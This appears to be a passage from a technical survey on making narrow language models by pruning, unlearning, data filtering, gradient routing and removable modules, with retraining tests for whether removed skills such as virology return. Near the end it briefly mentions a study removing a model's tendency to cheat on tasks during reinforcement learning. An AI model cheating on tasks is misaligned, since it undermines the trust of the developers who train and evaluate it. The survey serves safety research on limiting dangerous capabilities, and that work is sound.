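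For each kind of text, 13–23% of the experts had clearly more than their share of the neurons exclusive to that text. Together, these experts held 66–83% of those neurons. Someone who kept only these experts would lose the rest of the field's exclusive neurons and keep many neurons that serve other fields.

Even so, the experts that a model uses can differ sharply between fields. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the six models above, which has 256 experts in each layer. The 64 experts it used most for Wikipedia text and the 64 it used most for code had 16% in common, less than the 25% expected by chance. On code, the 128 experts it used most for code received 81% of the router's weight, while the 128 it used most for Wikipedia text received 38%. These figures measure which experts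 the model uses, not how well a pruned version would program.

Zhou and colleagues tested pruned models without retraining them. They removed half of the neurons in the experts of an earlier Qwen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that the choice of neurons greatly affected its programming. When they chose the neurons using eleven kinds of text, the model scored 4% on a test of basic Python problems. When they used only the five kinds that involve writing out an answer, it scored 67%. Recovery training might have narrowed the gap, as it did in Llama.

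### Skills outside the field

Michaud and colleagues tested their digit and Python models only within each model's target field, so the digit network may still recognise a 7, and the Python model, a pruned Llama, may still answer some virology questions.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, did measure general ability. They described the model they wanted by its language, field and task, such as summarising legal documents in Korean. For each requirement, they found the neurons whose removal least affected a layer's output across a set of relevant documents. They then removed only the neurons that were unimportant for every requirement, without retraining the model.

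They used this method to make a Chinese medical model from Mistral-Nemo, a general model with 12 billion weights. Its score on a Chinese medical exam fell from 50.6% to 48.7%, and its average on general tests fell from 59.3% to 52.4%. The model became a little narrower but was still a general one. In another experiment, they removed 45% of Llama3-8B, including some whole layers. The average score on the target tasks fell from 59.7 to 50.6. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 63.1 to 48.4, which is still above the score of about 25 expected from guessing.

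Zhao and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted smaller models that kept as much general ability as possible. Their method favours that outcome, since a neuron that matters for Chinese stays in the Chinese medical model even if it does nothing for medicine. The same results are discouraging for someone who wants to remove the other skills, because they show that a model can lose almost half its weights and still retain a good deal of knowledge about dozens of subjects.

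Pruning may remove skills that no one would choose to lose. When Martra removed 40% of Llama-3.2-1B's neurons without targeting any field, the model's scores for knowledge and mathematics fell, but its score on an instruction-following test rose from 10% to 15%.

The scores in these methods measure only what the retained skills need. A neuron that serves both Python and virology gets a high score for Python, and its usefulness for virology doesn't lower that score. A better score could penalise such neurons, but removing them would also damage the model's Python. Group lasso training avoided this problem in the parity puzzle by changing the network before pruning it. Another option is to separate the skills while the model is first learning them. Gradient routing does this by directing what the network learns from chosen data into chosen parts of it.

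## Training a model so that skills can be removed, and testing the removal

A model that answers virology questions badly may lack the skill, or it may still have most of it in a form that ordinary questions don't reveal. Unlearning, which means training a finished model further to erase a subject, can easily produce the second kind of model. A common unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject towards a random pattern and is designed to leave its representations of other subjects unchanged. The model's answers on the unwanted subject get much worse, but most of the circuits behind them may still be there.

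### Retraining as a test

Evaluators look for hidden skills by retraining the model on the unwanted subject and measuring how fast the skill returns. A hidden skill usually comes back after a little training, while a model that never had the skill has to learn it from scratch. Michaud and colleagues ran a short version of this test when they tried to recover the second subtask in their pruned parity networks. Some researchers count how many tokens of retraining the model needs to match an ordinary model trained on all the data. Others fix the amount of retraining and measure how good the model becomes. Either way, the result depends on the retraining data and settings, so if one attempt fails to recover the skill, a better one might still succeed.

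The test also needs a baseline, because any language model will learn some virology if it trains on enough virology papers. The usual baseline is a model trained on filtered data, with the virology material taken out before training starts. This model may still pick up some virology from related subjects or from passages the filter missed, but it has no hidden knowledge of the filtered material because it never trained on it. If a model whose virology skill was removed relearns virology as slowly as the filtered model learns it, that is good evidence that little of the skill was left.

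Models trained on filtered data resist retraining fairly well. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering made a model with 6.9 billion weights ten times more robust to retraining than the best safeguards added after training did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes filtered models of the same size that stayed resistant after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about biological threats.

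But filtering is expensive for a developer who wants several versions of a model, because each version needs its own training run. Someone also has to find all the unwanted material, some of which may be in otherwise harmless documents.

### Choosing where a network learns

Inaccurate labels are a serious problem in practice. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) mentions a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

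Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the unwanted material in the training data but controls where the network learns it. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. With gradient routing, that material mainly changes a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. It then treats three kinds of training data differently:

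| Training data | Reserved weights while the network makes its prediction | Weights that the example changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Only the reserved weights |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Off | Only the other weights |
| Everything else | On | All weights |

The developer switches the reserved weights off for some of the training data, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

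Shilov and colleagues found that little of the unwanted skill leaked into the rest of the network, even though unlabelled examples of it can change any weight. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They attribute this to the reserved weights specialising early, after which unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

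For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After removing biology, they retrained the model on a mix of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. They did the same with two filtered models and with an ordinary model to which they had applied RMU.

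| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Effect on medicine, chemistry and environment | Effect on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | Not given | Not given |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | −7% | +10% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | −38% | −5% |
| Filtering out biology and the three neighbouring fields | 92 million | −67% | +15% |

The effects are measured in training compute, so −38% means that the model was only as good as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute. Elsewhere the paper gives the general effect of gradient masking as −6% rather than −5%. The filtered models gained general knowledge because the same amount of training covered fewer subjects.

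The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took about two-thirds as much material as the original data contained. Gradient masking therefore seems to have removed biology about as thoroughly as filtering did. The masked model was also somewhat worse at everything else, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was equally poor. In this comparison, gradient masking did about as well as filtering out only biology, but the masked model regained biology faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

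Training can make a model more resistant to relearning a skill than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a collection of web text and trained models on the rest. Every 50 steps, they also took one step to raise the model's loss on some of the removed medical documents. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, had to be retrained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an ordinary model's loss on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering and RMU. General performance changed little. On medical questions, however, the model's advantage over a finer filter that works on single tokens had disappeared by the end of the longest retraining runs.

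Before retraining, this model was worse at medicine than the filtered model that had never seen those documents. Slow relearning can therefore mean that training has made a skill harder to learn, not just that the skill is absent, though either is enough for preventing misuse.

Token counts from different papers are not comparable. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model relearned medicine from 100,000 tokens, while the filtered Wikipedia models needed at least 85 million to relearn biology. The papers used different subjects, models and retraining methods. Glarou and Jaggi looked for the settings that would restore the skill with the fewest tokens, whereas Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 tokens of biology in a single retraining step.

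### Removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a module for each subject, made up of a small group of neurons in each layer. The rest of the network, the core, is always on. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and learns from every batch, while the core learns from only some of them. Switching the module off afterwards removes most of what the model learned specifically about virology.

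In their main experiment, they trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The four modules can each be turned on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

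Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (the ordinary model's full training)

A ratio of 1 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model does, and 0.6 means it predicts them as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The ratio should be close to 1 for retained skills and as low as possible for removed ones. Even perfect filtering doesn't bring the ratio near zero, because a model trained on English text and some general science can predict much of a virology paper. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the model has learned 60% as much virology as the ordinary model.

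GRAM nearly matched filtering on all four subjects, for both retained and removed skills. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, where the skills were topics such as alien encounters, the average ratio for removed topics was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. A little retraining raised these to 0.86 and 0.87. With MaxEnt, an unlearning method, retraining raised the ratio from 0.84 to 0.98, so the removed skill came back almost completely.

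The story experiments also show how hard it is to separate skills without harming them. When the core never learned from the special-topic stories, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics but only 0.88 for retained ones. When the core learned from all of these stories, the ratios rose to 0.89 for removed topics and 1.04 for retained ones. Training the core on these stories improved the retained skills but made the others harder to remove. In the experiment with the four real subjects, the core learned from half of the special batches.

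GRAM's advantage was clearest when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. Filtering treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text, while GRAM used unlabelled examples to train the core and all the modules. The average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. These figures come from models with 400 million weights, before any retraining. With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trained the core without the special subjects, then froze it and trained a small add-on for each subject.

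They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM performed close to filtering at every size, and both methods removed skills more effectively in larger models. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve at virology mainly by getting better at language in general, whereas larger ones learn more that is specific to virology, which removal can take away. But they ran the two largest sizes only once each. They also retrained models of every size on half a million tokens, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. This alone could make larger models look more resistant to retraining.

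### Keeping one field

Selective gradient masking and GRAM remove a few named skills from an otherwise broad model. Making a narrow model this way would require a label and a module for almost everything outside the model's field. Roland and colleagues tried at most 20 modules, for story topics.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) takes the opposite approach with a mixture-of-experts model of the same name, keeping one field and dropping the rest. An ordinary model of this type chooses experts separately for each token, so a single page of mathematics may use most of them. During EMO's training, the router first averages its scores for each expert over a whole document, then picks a pool of experts that every token in the document must use. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that work together come to specialise in subjects without anyone having to label the documents.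 EMO's groups of experts match topics such as health or US politics, while those in a comparable standard model match features such as prepositions and proper names.

EMO has 14 billion weights, with 128 experts in each layer, and uses about a billion weights for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens. To make a smaller model for a field, they used a few examples from the field to find the experts it relied on most and discarded the others. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered accuracy on that field by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for the standard model. Keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3 points, compared with 15.

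The full EMO model did about as well as the standard one on multiple-choice exams, though slightly worse on some tests that require written answers. It may also be possible to add this structure to a finished model. Wang and colleagues took a standard model and trained it with document pools for another 50 billion tokens. When they then kept only a quarter of its experts, its score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, fell by 3.5 points, while EMO's fell by 1.4 points after the same cut.

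These results show that a field can depend on a small part of a network if training encourages it, but not that the part is narrow. Wang and colleagues tested each set of experts only on the field they had chosen it for, so we don't know how well the mathematics experts would answer history questions. Small sets of experts did as well as or better than models of the same size trained from scratch on specific fields, but worse on a miscellaneous "other" category, which indirectly suggests that they lose breadth. No one retrained a reduced EMO model to see how fast other skills return. Every reduced model also keeps the attention heads and one shared expert per layer, all of which learned from every subject. Wang and colleagues mention controlling risky skills only as a future use.

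### What could still go wrong

Roland and colleagues say that some skills may overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly. The damage to medicine and chemistry in the Wikipedia model suggests how much an attempt could harm other skills.

Leading AI models are far larger than any of these, and they go through long later stages of training, in which they learn to follow instructions and solve problems by trial and error. Roland and colleagues don't know whether those stages would strengthen the separation or weaken it. Ward, Hu and colleagues used gradient routing in later training, on models with up to 32 billion weights, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). However, they used it to remove a tendency to cheat on tasks rather than knowledge of a field.

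Roland and colleagues evaluate GRAM only by its loss, as Shilov and colleagues do for selective gradient masking. Loss usually tracks ability, but it averages over many tokens, and a dangerous skill may depend on only a few of them. Shilov and colleagues also expect that someone could give their model the missing knowledge in a prompt, as with models trained on filtered data.

Finally, developers have to decide before training what to remove. *Pristine Models* (2026), which applies a similar idea to image generators, notes that new restrictions may emerge later and will still require unlearning.

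### Checking a claim that a model is narrow

Anyone who claims to have made a narrow model should be able to answer these questions:

- How does the model compare with a good general model in its own field?
- Which skills outside the field did the developers test, and did they include closely related ones?
- How much retraining brings a removed skill back, and did the testers look for the fastest way to do it?
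- How much does a filtered model need under the same conditions?
- Did the tests include practical tasks, with reference material in the prompt, or only loss?
- Did the developers test the version they released, after all its later training?
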